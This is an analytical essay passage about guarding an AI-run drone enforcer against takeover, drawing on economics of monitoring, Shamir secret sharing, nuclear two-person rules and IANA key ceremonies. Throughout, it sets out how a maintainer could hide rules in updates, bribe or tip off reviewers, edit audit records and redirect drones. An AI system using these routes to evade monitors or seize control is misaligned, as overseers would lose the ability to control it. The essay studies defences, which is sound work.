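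Self-interest can also end the regress. If the guardians and their supervisors are both corrupt, citizens can vote the supervisors out in free elections. Supervisors who expect this have a reason to control the guardians. R may not hold elections, but the parties can dismiss the people who supervise M, as voters can dismiss a minister. When a minister loses an election, officials stop taking his orders, and police can remove him if he won't leave. Under the pact, the enforcer removes a dismissed supervisor by stopping his salary through the payment system and having drones escort him out. If M can redirect the enforcer, it can keep a friendly supervisor in office even after all three parties have dismissed him.

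Hurwicz also describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials caught them with a sting operation. The operation advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they may well have acted out of self-interest. An ambitious prosecutor could do the same to M, but she has to believe that prosecuting M will help her career. If she thinks M will soon be choosing the ministers, she would do better to seek its favor.

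Finally, Hurwicz suggests that guards could form a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. For the pact, a review office could check M's updates and B's accountants could audit the review office, while the enforcer that M maintains watches B. Three guards are then enough, and none goes unwatched. But Hurwicz says the circle works if watching makes people honest, which is the thing in doubt. The guards could instead split the treasure, and each would then have a good reason to report that the others were honest.

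### Officials who judge one another

Watching a guard is harder than watching a treasure. If guard 1's job includes watching guard 3, then guard 2 needs to know what guard 3 has been doing in order to judge guard 1. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2009) concludes that guards who watch one another in a circle have to do some of the judging together.

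Myerson also explains why a single judge would be tempted to cheat. An official will abuse his power unless he stands to lose a reward worth at least his gain from abuse divided by the chance of being caught. The employer could recover the cost of this reward by requiring each new official to pay a deposit, refunded at retirement if no evidence of abuse has appeared. But whoever holds the deposits then gains by convicting honest officials and selling their posts again, and at the top of a government there may be no neutral party to stop him.

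This temptation is central to Myerson's model of a ruler and a provincial governor. The ruler can't see whether the governor is corrupt. He sees only crises, which happen under honest governors too, but more often under corrupt ones. He therefore keeps an account of the future rewards he owes her and reduces it after each crisis. Suppose corruption is worth 6 a year to her and raises the expected number of crises from 0.2 to 0.5 a year. To keep her honest, he must then deduct 6 ÷ 0.3, or 20, for each crisis.

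Suppose also that she could gain 60 by rebelling. The ruler must always owe her at least 80, so that she still has 60 to lose after the next crisis. If he owes her 90 when a crisis occurs, deducting 20 would leave her with 70, which is below that minimum. So he puts her on trial. With probability 7/8 she keeps her post and is owed 80, and otherwise she loses everything. This leaves her with 70 on average, so her expected loss is the necessary 20.

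The ruler would always rather dismiss a high official who is on trial, because he could then sell her post. He is deterred because his other high officials watch the trial. If he cheats her, they will stop believing his promises to them, and may turn corrupt or rebel. The officials he supervises therefore also restrain him, so the chain of guardians forms a circle.

The parties could copy this by treating outages and security failures as M's crises and by judging M's engineers in front of their colleagues. An honest engineer could then expect fair treatment, since the rest of M would stop trusting the parties if they cheated her. However, Myerson assumes that the governor can't rebel while she is at court. An engineer may have hidden a rule that takes effect as soon as somebody cancels her access. She could then rebel even during her trial, and the parties could never safely dismiss her.

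### Rules that hold because people expect them to

The officials in Myerson's court restrain the ruler because each expects the others to react if he cheats. Myerson thinks constitutions work this way too, and compares them with chess. Either player could grab the other's king, but people who heard about it would think less of him. Similarly, anyone could write a rival constitution on bigger parchment, but other people would punish him for treason because each expects the rest to keep following the old one.

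Basu's *The republic of beliefs* bases an approach to law on such expectations. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes his claim that "the state is nothing but a set of beliefs". A written law has no effect if the police won't arrest, prosecutors won't prosecute and judges won't rule, and each of them decides partly by guessing what the others will do. On this view, the regress can end in a shared expectation, rather than a last person, that people will act against anyone who breaks the rules, including anyone who should have acted and did not.

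Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applies the idea to citizens who want to keep officials within limits. They face a coordination problem, because resistance is useful only if enough citizens resist together. According to a transcript of Weingast's argument on the educational site PolicyEd, democracies fail when leaders don't believe that citizens can or will unite against them.

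M could exploit the same difficulty by cheating one party at a time. Suppose M diverts 10 of B's revenue and leaves R and A alone. Resisting M costs each party 3 and works only if at least two of them take part. R and A gain nothing today by helping B, so they will help only if they expect to be M's next victims and expect B to help them in return. If all three expect this, M will probably not try.

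The parties also need to agree on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that ordinary people can enforce rules without a central authority if they have a reason to punish offenders and a shared way of deciding who the offenders are. The parties could agree in advance that any update missing from a joint register is a breach, whatever it contains. They would then not have to settle whether an update was harmful while M was defending it.

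Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, study the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, obeying an illegal order earns an official 5. If the ruler later falls, an official who obeyed has a 50% chance of being punished and losing 40. When most officials obey, the ruler has a 10% chance of falling, so the official expects to lose 2 and obeys. When most officials refuse, the ruler has a 70% chance of falling, so the official expects to lose 14 and refuses. The same law and penalties can therefore produce either general obedience or general refusal. Dragu and Polborn think that well-known laws can help, because each official can learn from them which orders the others are likely to resist.

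M's chief engineer would be in the ruler's position if he needed fifty colleagues to keep the drones flying after a takeover. If each of them expected the rest to refuse, he would fail even though nobody had authority over him. But the enforcer has replaced many of the people whose expectations used to matter, and a drone does not hesitate, as a soldier might, over what could happen to it in five years. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends building AI agents that notice social disapproval and adjust their behaviour in response, which might make an enforcer hesitate somewhat as a soldier would. However, M would train the enforcer and could remove that hesitation.

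Expectations can also work in M's favour. In AD 41 the Roman Senate's soldiers deserted it overnight, once they no longer expected the republic to return. If most officials in the capital came to believe that M had won, each would have a reason to obey M because the others did. People also can't coordinate against a breach they haven't noticed, so the parties still need somebody to search M's updates for hidden rules.

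### Testing the reviewer in secret

Someone who is supposed to search M's updates can easily pretend to have done so. Rahman (2012) designs a contract for this problem in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* Rahman's 2010 working paper introduces the problem with an example in which Ann owns a restaurant and Bob is supposed to count the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. If Ann pays Bob a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays him for each mismatch he reports, he can report one every night without counting.

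So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report will earn him his wage unless he counts. Rahman points to similar real tests by American airport security officials, who put images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and by police departments, which have left wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers.

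The parties could test a reviewer of M's updates in the same way. Suppose 5% of updates carry a planted fault, and the reviewer loses 1 in effort for each update she checks, gains 30 for each correct report, and loses 2 for each false alarm.

| What the reviewer does | Average earnings per update |
|---|---|
| Checks each update and reports what she finds | 0.05 × 30 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Never checks and never reports | 0 |
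| Never checks and always reports | 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.4 |

She does best by checking, even though nobody watches her, but the margin is fairly small. If careful checking finds only 60% of the planted faults, she earns 0.9 on average for an effort of 1 and would do better not to check. The parties could plant faults in only 0.5% of updates, but they would then have to pay her 300 for each correct report to keep her average earnings the same.

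Rahman's contract stops the regress at the reviewer. If she finds a shortcut that makes her reports less accurate, the planted faults will eventually expose it. If her reports remain exactly as informative whatever M does, she is still catching M's faults, so nobody needs to stop her from taking the shortcut.

Under this contract, Bob loses his wage by telling the truth if a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing. This hardly matters in Rahman's model, because Bob's reports deter the staff from stealing, but the parties can't assume that M's engineers will behave so well. The parties would have to investigate every alarm and reward the reviewer for genuine faults too. This is much less work than checking every update, but M will often insist that the alarm was false, and somebody will have to decide whether it was.

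Someone must also plant the faults in M's work, keep them secret from the reviewer, and remove them before they reach an armed drone. If R's staff do this, R could plant a fault he means to use and, if the reviewer finds it, call it a test. To reassure A and B, R could give them a fingerprint of each planted fault beforehand. The fingerprint would reveal nothing by itself, but A and B could use it later to check that the fault was on R's list. The planted faults must also resemble the ones M would hide, or the reviewer will learn to find the wrong kind.

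Somebody then has to pay the rewards for planted faults, which would average 300 a year with 200 updates a year, and the reviewer has to trust that the money will come. The parties may not pay reliably. In one version of Rahman's contract, payments between the monitor and the workers cancel out, so the employer gains nothing by lying about the tests and nobody needs to monitor him. But R, A and B would each gain if M owed them a favour.

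The contracts' most serious weakness is their "overt failure to be collusion-proof", as Rahman puts it. If anybody in M learns which updates carry planted faults, he can tell the reviewer, perhaps without asking for anything in return. She then earns 1.5 per update instead of 0.5, because she no longer spends effort on checking, and M's other updates go through unread.

### When the reviewer takes a bribe

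A reviewer who checks can still take a bribe to stay silent. In *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017), an inspector sees whether someone has committed a crime and can destroy the evidence for a bribe. The employer sometimes discovers the false report, and the inspector then loses her wage.

Suppose M gains 10 from a bad update, prosecution would cost M 40, and the parties discover a false report one time in five. If bribery were impossible, the reviewer would need no extra pay, because she would have no reason to lie. If M can bribe her, it will offer up to 10. With an extra wage of 50, she would lose 10 on average by lying, so M would have to pay her its entire gain. With any lower wage, M could bribe her and still profit.

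Ortner and Chassang show that the parties can save money by keeping wages secret. Suppose they pay the extra 50 to a quarter of the reviewers, chosen at random, and nothing extra to the rest. M doesn't know which kind of reviewer it faces, so it can be sure of success only with a bribe of 10, which would use up its whole gain. A tiny bribe would satisfy three reviewers in four, but the fourth would report M. A one-in-four chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 10, which also uses up the gain. The average extra wage is 12.5 instead of 50. The best possible scheme, with many wage levels, reduces it to about 6.8.

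Secret wages do not always help. Reviewers may already differ, in ways M can't see, in how much they dislike taking bribes. Ortner and Chassang find that random wages can then either deter crime or encourage it, depending on how that dislike is distributed. The parties also couldn't judge a scheme by how many alarms it raised, because a low count could mean either that M was behaving or that it was bribing every reviewer.

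These calculations assume that M can't change the numbers in them. Since the reviewers' salaries go through the payment system, M could look up who receives the extra 50 and bribe only those who don't. The parties would then have to pay the full 50 to everyone. If M also edited the auditors' records so that the auditors discovered only one false report in fifty, the necessary wage would rise to 500. And if the drones ignored any order to detain M's members, prosecution might cost M less than 10. M would then not need to bribe anyone, because the bad update would be profitable even after an honest report.

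### What M cannot reach

Premise 5 is too strict because it requires a guardian who needs no guarding. Officials may still restrain one another even if none of them should be trusted alone, and a reviewer may check carefully because she fears missing a planted fault.

The requirement of independence is much harder to dismiss. A supervisor needs a salary, records he can trust and somebody to carry out his orders, and M may be able to interfere with all three. The parties could protect the secret tests fairly easily. B could pay the reviewers from an account outside the payment system, and the parties could keep the list of planted faults on machines that M doesn't maintain. Prosecutors and judges would also depend on the small police force outside the enforcer's control, as would anyone carrying out a dismissal.

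All of this helps mostly before a takeover. Afterwards, an honest engineer can still refuse to work for M, and other people can join her if they expect others to do the same. How much this restrains M depends on how many mechanics, suppliers and programmers it still needs. If it needs two hundred, a general refusal could ground the drones within weeks, but M could probably pay five people whatever they asked.

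The parties can therefore end the regress only by keeping some money and force away from the enforcer, which weakens the pact. B could use the reviewers' account to hire soldiers, and police who can arrest an engineer can also arrest one of A's ministers. If the parties hold back less, the enforcer can protect them from one another better, but they are less able to restrain M.

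## Dividing maintenance among rivals

The parties could also leave all the money and force with the enforcer but divide its maintenance among rival teams, so that no team can change it alone. A maintenance team would then need signatures from people who have no reason to trust it, and conspirators would need accomplices in rival camps. The basic tool is *threshold control*, in which a change takes effect only if at least *m* of *n* keyholders agree.

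### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no five, to be able to open a cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir instead hides a number, such as the cabinet's combination, in a curve.

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *m* points determine a polynomial of degree *m* − 1. Any three holders can therefore recover the secret number if it is the height of a parabola at zero and each holder has the height at a different nonzero point. For example, if the secret is 7 and the parabola is 7 + 2*x* + *x*², five holders get its heights at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three can recover the secret by computing 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7, and any other three can do so with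 different multipliers.

Without the third holder, the first two know only that the secret is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 plus the third holder's number, which could be anything. Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps every possible secret exactly as likely as before, so two holders learn nothing about it.

A holder can still cheat when the three combine their numbers. If the first holder claims to have 11 instead of 10, the result is 10 instead of 7. The others get the wrong secret, but he knows that his lie added 3 and can subtract it to get the right one. Tompa and Woll showed in *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* that a small change to the scheme prevents cheating.

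The machine that reassembles the key is a bigger worry for the pact. Shamir imagines a company whose machine accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's signature key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. Whoever maintains that machine, probably M in the pact, could make it keep a copy of the key. To avoid this, the parties could give each keyholder a separate key and have the drones accept an update only if it carries three valid signatures. The rule requiring three signatures would have to be stored in a part of the drone that no update can change, or M could lower the requirement to one.

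### How many signatures to require

Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. With one key, the chance of misuse is 10%. It falls to about 0.9% if three of five keyholders must sign, and to 0.001% if all five must sign. But requiring all five lets a single corrupt holder block every repair, and the chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 41%.

| Signatures needed | Corrupt holders can force a bad update | Corrupt holders can block every repair |
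|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The parties can require different numbers of signatures for different tasks. Two might be enough to renew the credentials of all the drones at once, since that keeps the enforcer running without changing what it does. New software could need four. Corrupt holders would then have a 0.05% chance of being able to let the credentials lapse, and the same chance of being able to force through bad software, but an 8% chance of being able to block a software repair.

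### When five keyholders count as one

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If A appoints three of the five holders and they obey A's leader, he can change the enforcer alone. If there is a 10% chance that he is willing to misuse that power, the probability of misuse is back at 10%. Shamir describes giving a company's president three pieces of the key so that he can sign alone. A's leader would have the same power, although the rule would still appear to require three people.

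A shared background can do similar damage less visibly. Suppose one firm trained all five holders, and there is a 2% chance that it recruited them all for a plot. The probability of misuse when three of the five must sign then rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. Adding more holders hardly helps if the same firm trains them too. With nine holders and five required signatures, the risk from independent corruption falls to 0.09%, but the total risk is still about 2.1%.

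Threats work faster than bribes. If three of the holders live in the capital, R's police could detain all three in one night. Holders who live in different countries are safer from this, but would be harder for the parties to bring together for a repair.

### Two people and a nuclear weapon

American nuclear forces require two people for maintenance as well as launches. The rule is meant to prevent anyone from carrying out a wrong or unauthorised procedure alone on a weapon or its critical parts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). In missile silos, crews have to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

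A second keyholder is a safeguard only if he can judge what the first is doing. The U.S. Air Force requires both members of a two-person team to pass a reliability programme, complete training and be able to notice promptly when the other does something wrong. This is a demanding standard for the enforcer's keyholders. If R appoints a loyal colonel who can't read code, the colonel will sign whatever M's engineer tells him is safe. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the colonel has formal authority and the engineer has real authority. If only one of three signers understands an update, the parties are relying on that person's judgement.

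An older Department of Defense directive also barred people from these teams if they had access to Sigma 14, a category of secret information about ways to defeat a weapon's safeguards. The parties could similarly deny the update keys to the engineers who search the drones for flaws.

The rule protects mainly against one person acting alone. It offers less protection against an order from above, because both members of an American team obey the same chain of command. Two keyholders in a pact would have the same weakness if both answered to M's chief engineer.

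### The keys to the internet's root zone

The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses, and the root zone is the list at the top of that system. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the answers, and those signatures depend on one master key. IANA keeps the key on behalf of the non-profit ICANN, in special devices in two guarded buildings in California and Virginia.

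IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven keyholders from separate organisations to activate a device. None of them may have ties to ICANN, to its affiliate that operates the key, or to Verisign, the company that signs the root zone. Recovering a backup takes five of seven people, who must prove every year that they still have their pieces. IANA publishes the PIN for every keyholder's card, 11223344, so the safeguards are the locks, the number of people and the witnesses.

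The keyholders meet about four times a year for a ceremony in which staff follow a detailed script while outside witnesses watch, and anyone can see the live stream. Davies (2020), writing as the head of IANA's services in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, says the design mainly guards against unnoticed access, because IANA can replace the key once it knows of a break-in. IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the key's management without an exception. That is a good record, but such audits can't show how the keyholders would respond to a very large bribe.

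Two problems in 2020 tested the arrangement. In February the lock on a safe failed, and a locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into it, which delayed the ceremony by four days. By April the pandemic had stopped the keyholders from travelling. Four of the seven sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles, who acted for them while they took part by video. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, in case the group couldn't meet again soon.

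Davies also mentions that IANA designed its buildings so that, in a disaster, staff could use the key without the minimum number of keyholders. It had already drilled open the deposit boxes of two keyholders who resigned. So the outsiders have less blocking power than "three of seven" suggests, though staff probably couldn't bypass them in secret.

This works for the root zone because a breach can be remedied once it is discovered. Under the pact, if A's keyholder is stuck at the border and R's staff drill open his box on camera, everybody will know, but the drones may already have new orders. Dispersing roles around the world to prevent collusion would also make recovery harder, as Davies found in 2020, when it became "basically your worst enemy".

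### Dividing the people and the work

Each party could appoint some of M's engineers. An engineer appointed by A has good reason to report a plot by R's engineers, and A can protect him if he does. But A also gains a trained person inside the enforcer, and engineers who work together for years may become more loyal to one another than to the parties that appointed them.

Rotation gives them less time to form such ties and makes it harder for one engineer to become irreplaceable, but it also moves people on just as they have learned the system. Shamir's scheme makes changing keyholders easier, because a new curve with the same height at zero gives everyone new pieces without changing the key, and old pieces don't combine with new ones. But three former holders who kept pieces from the same curve could still rebuild the key, so if several leave together, the parties should change the key itself.

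The parties could also choose reviewers at random for each update. Suppose each update needs approval from three of ten reviewers, and three of the ten belong to a plot. The chance that a random panel consists of the three plotters is one in 120, but over a year of 200 updates, the chance that this happens at least once is 81%. If an engineer in the plot learns who the reviewers are before he finishes his work, he can wait for that panel before tampering with an update. The parties should therefore draw the panel only after he has submitted the final version, so that any update he tampers with has a 119 in 120 chance of going to at least one honest reviewer.

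In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend dividing the development process among teams and having several people review all the code. They think different human teams should control different stages even after AI can do all the work. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) describes a similar division for the root zone, in which one organisation checks requested changes and another makes them. For the enforcer, one team could write updates and another could install them. The installers would compare fingerprints to stop a last-minute substitution, but they would still install any hidden flaw that the reviewers had missed.

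Davidson and colleagues also want several independent suppliers of military AI, so that one supplier's disloyal systems couldn't carry out a coup alone. Two rival firms could each maintain half the drones, with each ready to take over the other's half. Otherwise, each firm would have its own veto, and the two together would have more power than a single maintainer. Each firm's drones would also need orders to defend the parties against the other firm's drones, since even a small part of a force might carry out a coup if the rest did nothing.

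### Making everyone wait

A waiting period between approval and use gives people time to find a bad change. According to ICANN, computers that check signatures must observe a new IANA master key for 30 days before they trust it automatically. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a forger would therefore have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month. IANA published its latest key in January 2025 and began using it on 11 October 2026. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reports in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the change went ahead on schedule and that ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027. ICANN had received reports of problems with some systems but was still assessing whether they were related to the change.

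A waiting period before an update is installed helps only if someone examines the update during it. Andres Freund disclosed the XZ Utils backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, so a 30-day wait would have ended a few days too early. Even a longer wait would have been useless if the new version had sat in a sealed file instead of running on his machine. The parties would therefore have to run each update on their unarmed test drones during the wait.

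### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

All these divisions slow M down and cost money, and R could use the delay or the expense as a reason to abolish them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader "could remove many of these mitigations" on the way to seizing power, but they still expect the mitigations to help. The leader has no authority to remove some of them, such as contract terms that a supplier enforces, and others protect powerful people who would object. A safeguard that hardly slows anyone down is also harder to attack as wasteful.

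Their other reason is that many leaders may be opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't work for years to get it. This seems plausible for M's engineers too, since someone who would never recruit four accomplices might still misuse a key he held alone. The argument is weaker for R, who has already worked for years to win power and would know exactly which safeguard was in his way.

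Davidson and colleagues add that people who don't yet know who will be in a position to seize power all have reason to agree on safeguards. The parties know least about who that will be before the handover. Afterwards, the party with the most friends in M will consider the reviews excessive.

### A repair that can't wait

An urgent security repair makes these safeguards conflict. Imagine a flaw that gives hackers a 1% chance each day of taking over the drones, and an update meant to fix it. If the update contains a hidden rule, testers have a 2% chance each day of finding it. Waiting 30 days before installing the update gives testers a 45% chance of finding such a rule, but also gives hackers a 26% chance of taking over the drones in the meantime.

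If one urgent update in a hundred is bad, the parties should wait only if a bad update would harm them about 57 times as much as a successful attack. But M decides which updates to call urgent, and a dishonest engineer would call a bad update urgent, so the share could be higher. If it is one in five, the parties should wait if a bad update would do only about three times as much harm as a successful attack.

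Collecting signatures also takes time. If each of five keyholders answers within an hour with probability 0.8, at least three answer 94% of the time, but all five answer only 33% of the time. If two of the holders belong to A and deliberately stay silent while A's officers march on the palace, the other three must all answer, which has a 51% chance. IANA avoids the problem by signing months of material in advance, and its policy allows 30 days' notice for a ceremony, but keyholders can't sign a repair in advance for a flaw that nobody has found.

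The parties could define an emergency before one happens. The U.S. Air Force allows a breach of the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security, and explicitly excludes war exercises. IANA found in 2020 that it had a plan for holding a ceremony without enough keyholders but hadn't clearly defined when to use it.

They could also limit emergency changes. Any two keyholders might be able to switch off a faulty function or restore the previous version immediately, while anything new would still need four signatures and a wait. Two keyholders could then block the AI's actions but not redirect them. This arrangement wouldn't save R if the flaw were in the software that recognises genuine commands, because switching that off would ground the drones while A's officers were on their way.

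### One supplier beneath all the rivals

Rival teams may still depend on the same chip. The root zone had this problem despite its two buildings and keyholders from many organisations. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) announced that the maker of its key-storage devices was leaving the business. IANA had chosen the devices partly because no other viable product had the highest security certification. The devices couldn't export the key to another company's hardware.

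The supplier apparently had no wish to control anything, but its decision changed IANA's plans. IANA generated a new master key that year and then abandoned it, because the key would have outlived support for the hardware. A timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, shows that a key change planned for 2021 slipped to 2026, first because of the pandemic and then because of the devices. IANA looked for spare devices and fresh batteries while it chose a replacement. Parties with a stockpile have years to respond to a chip supplier with this kind of blocking power.

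A flaw hidden in the chip would be worse. If the chip in every drone counts the signatures, its designer could make it accept a single signature of his own, bypassing the five keyholders. Buying from two suppliers would reduce this risk, but few firms make such specialised equipment, so organisations that want independent suppliers may still end up with the same one. Verisign's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* shows that Verisign and IANA had used the same discontinued product, and both then moved to devices from Thales. Davidson and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where several weapons makers might all design their systems with one AI project's models.

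Suppose the parties do find a second chip maker, and each maker has an independent 5% chance of hiding a flaw. If each maker equips half the drones, the chance that one of them can redirect the whole force falls from 5% to zero, unless they conspire, but the chance that someone can redirect at least half rises from 5% to 9.75%. The parties could instead put both chips in every drone and let it act only when the chips agree. Redirecting the drones would then require flaws in both chips, a 0.25% chance, but a flaw in either would let its maker stop them, a 9.75% chance. This is another form of threshold control, and it again makes the drones harder to redirect but easier to block.

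### Keyholders who join against the ruler

Like corrupt keyholders, loyal ones can be dangerous. Suppose R, A and B each appoint two keyholders, and any change needs four of the six signatures. No party can act alone, and M can't act without keyholders from at least two parties. But A and B together have four signatures, so they can redirect the drones against R if their keyholders do as they ask.

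Two of the parties may well want to join against the third. Suppose the pact gives R 40% of the state's revenue, and A and B 30% each. By joining against R, A and B could take 50% each. R could then offer B 60% and keep 40%, which would leave both better off, and A could outbid R in turn. No division is safe, because some pair can always do better by excluding the third party.

The parties could require five signatures, so that each has a veto. R is then safe from A and B, but he can also refuse repairs. If he expects to owe A valuable offices next spring, he may let the enforcer break down over the winter. A could do the same before a march on the palace.

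A compromise would let four keyholders approve repairs but require all six to approve changes to the pact's terms. Somebody must then decide whether an update is a repair or a change of terms, and a software repair can alter what the enforcer does without altering the text of the terms. A and B could describe an update against R as a repair and approve it themselves.

Davidson and colleagues discuss a related danger in asking a committee to interpret an AI's rules. If powerful AI systems always deferred to the committee, the committee could use them to stage a coup. Courts don't have this power today because soldiers would probably ignore a judge who claimed the right to run the country, whereas a drone would obey once it found four valid signatures. Davidson and colleagues suggest having the AI predict what the committee would decide in good faith, but concede that this is harder to define.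 It would also give more power to whoever trained the AI to make the prediction.

Dividing the keys among the parties therefore moves much of the power to redirect the AI from M back to R, A and B. This ends the regress of guardians in the sense that no outsider has to guard the parties, but the parties then guard one another, as they did before the pact. B might refuse to join A against R for fear that A could later abandon B in the same way, and the old balance of power rested on that same fear.

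The new balance has some advantages over a military one. R and A might each expect to win a battle and so fight one, but both can easily count four keys. A change also needs a recorded signature from each keyholder, so B can find out who betrayed it, which is harder after a secret order to a regiment.

But it is also easier to overturn. A's officers once had to persuade soldiers and risk their lives, whereas now A needs two signatures from B. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a coup is harder to deter when it demands less of the plotters. The parties could require a 30-day delay before any change that affects one of them, which would give R a month's warning if A and B joined against him. To use that warning, R would need either a better offer for B or soldiers whom the enforcer doesn't command.
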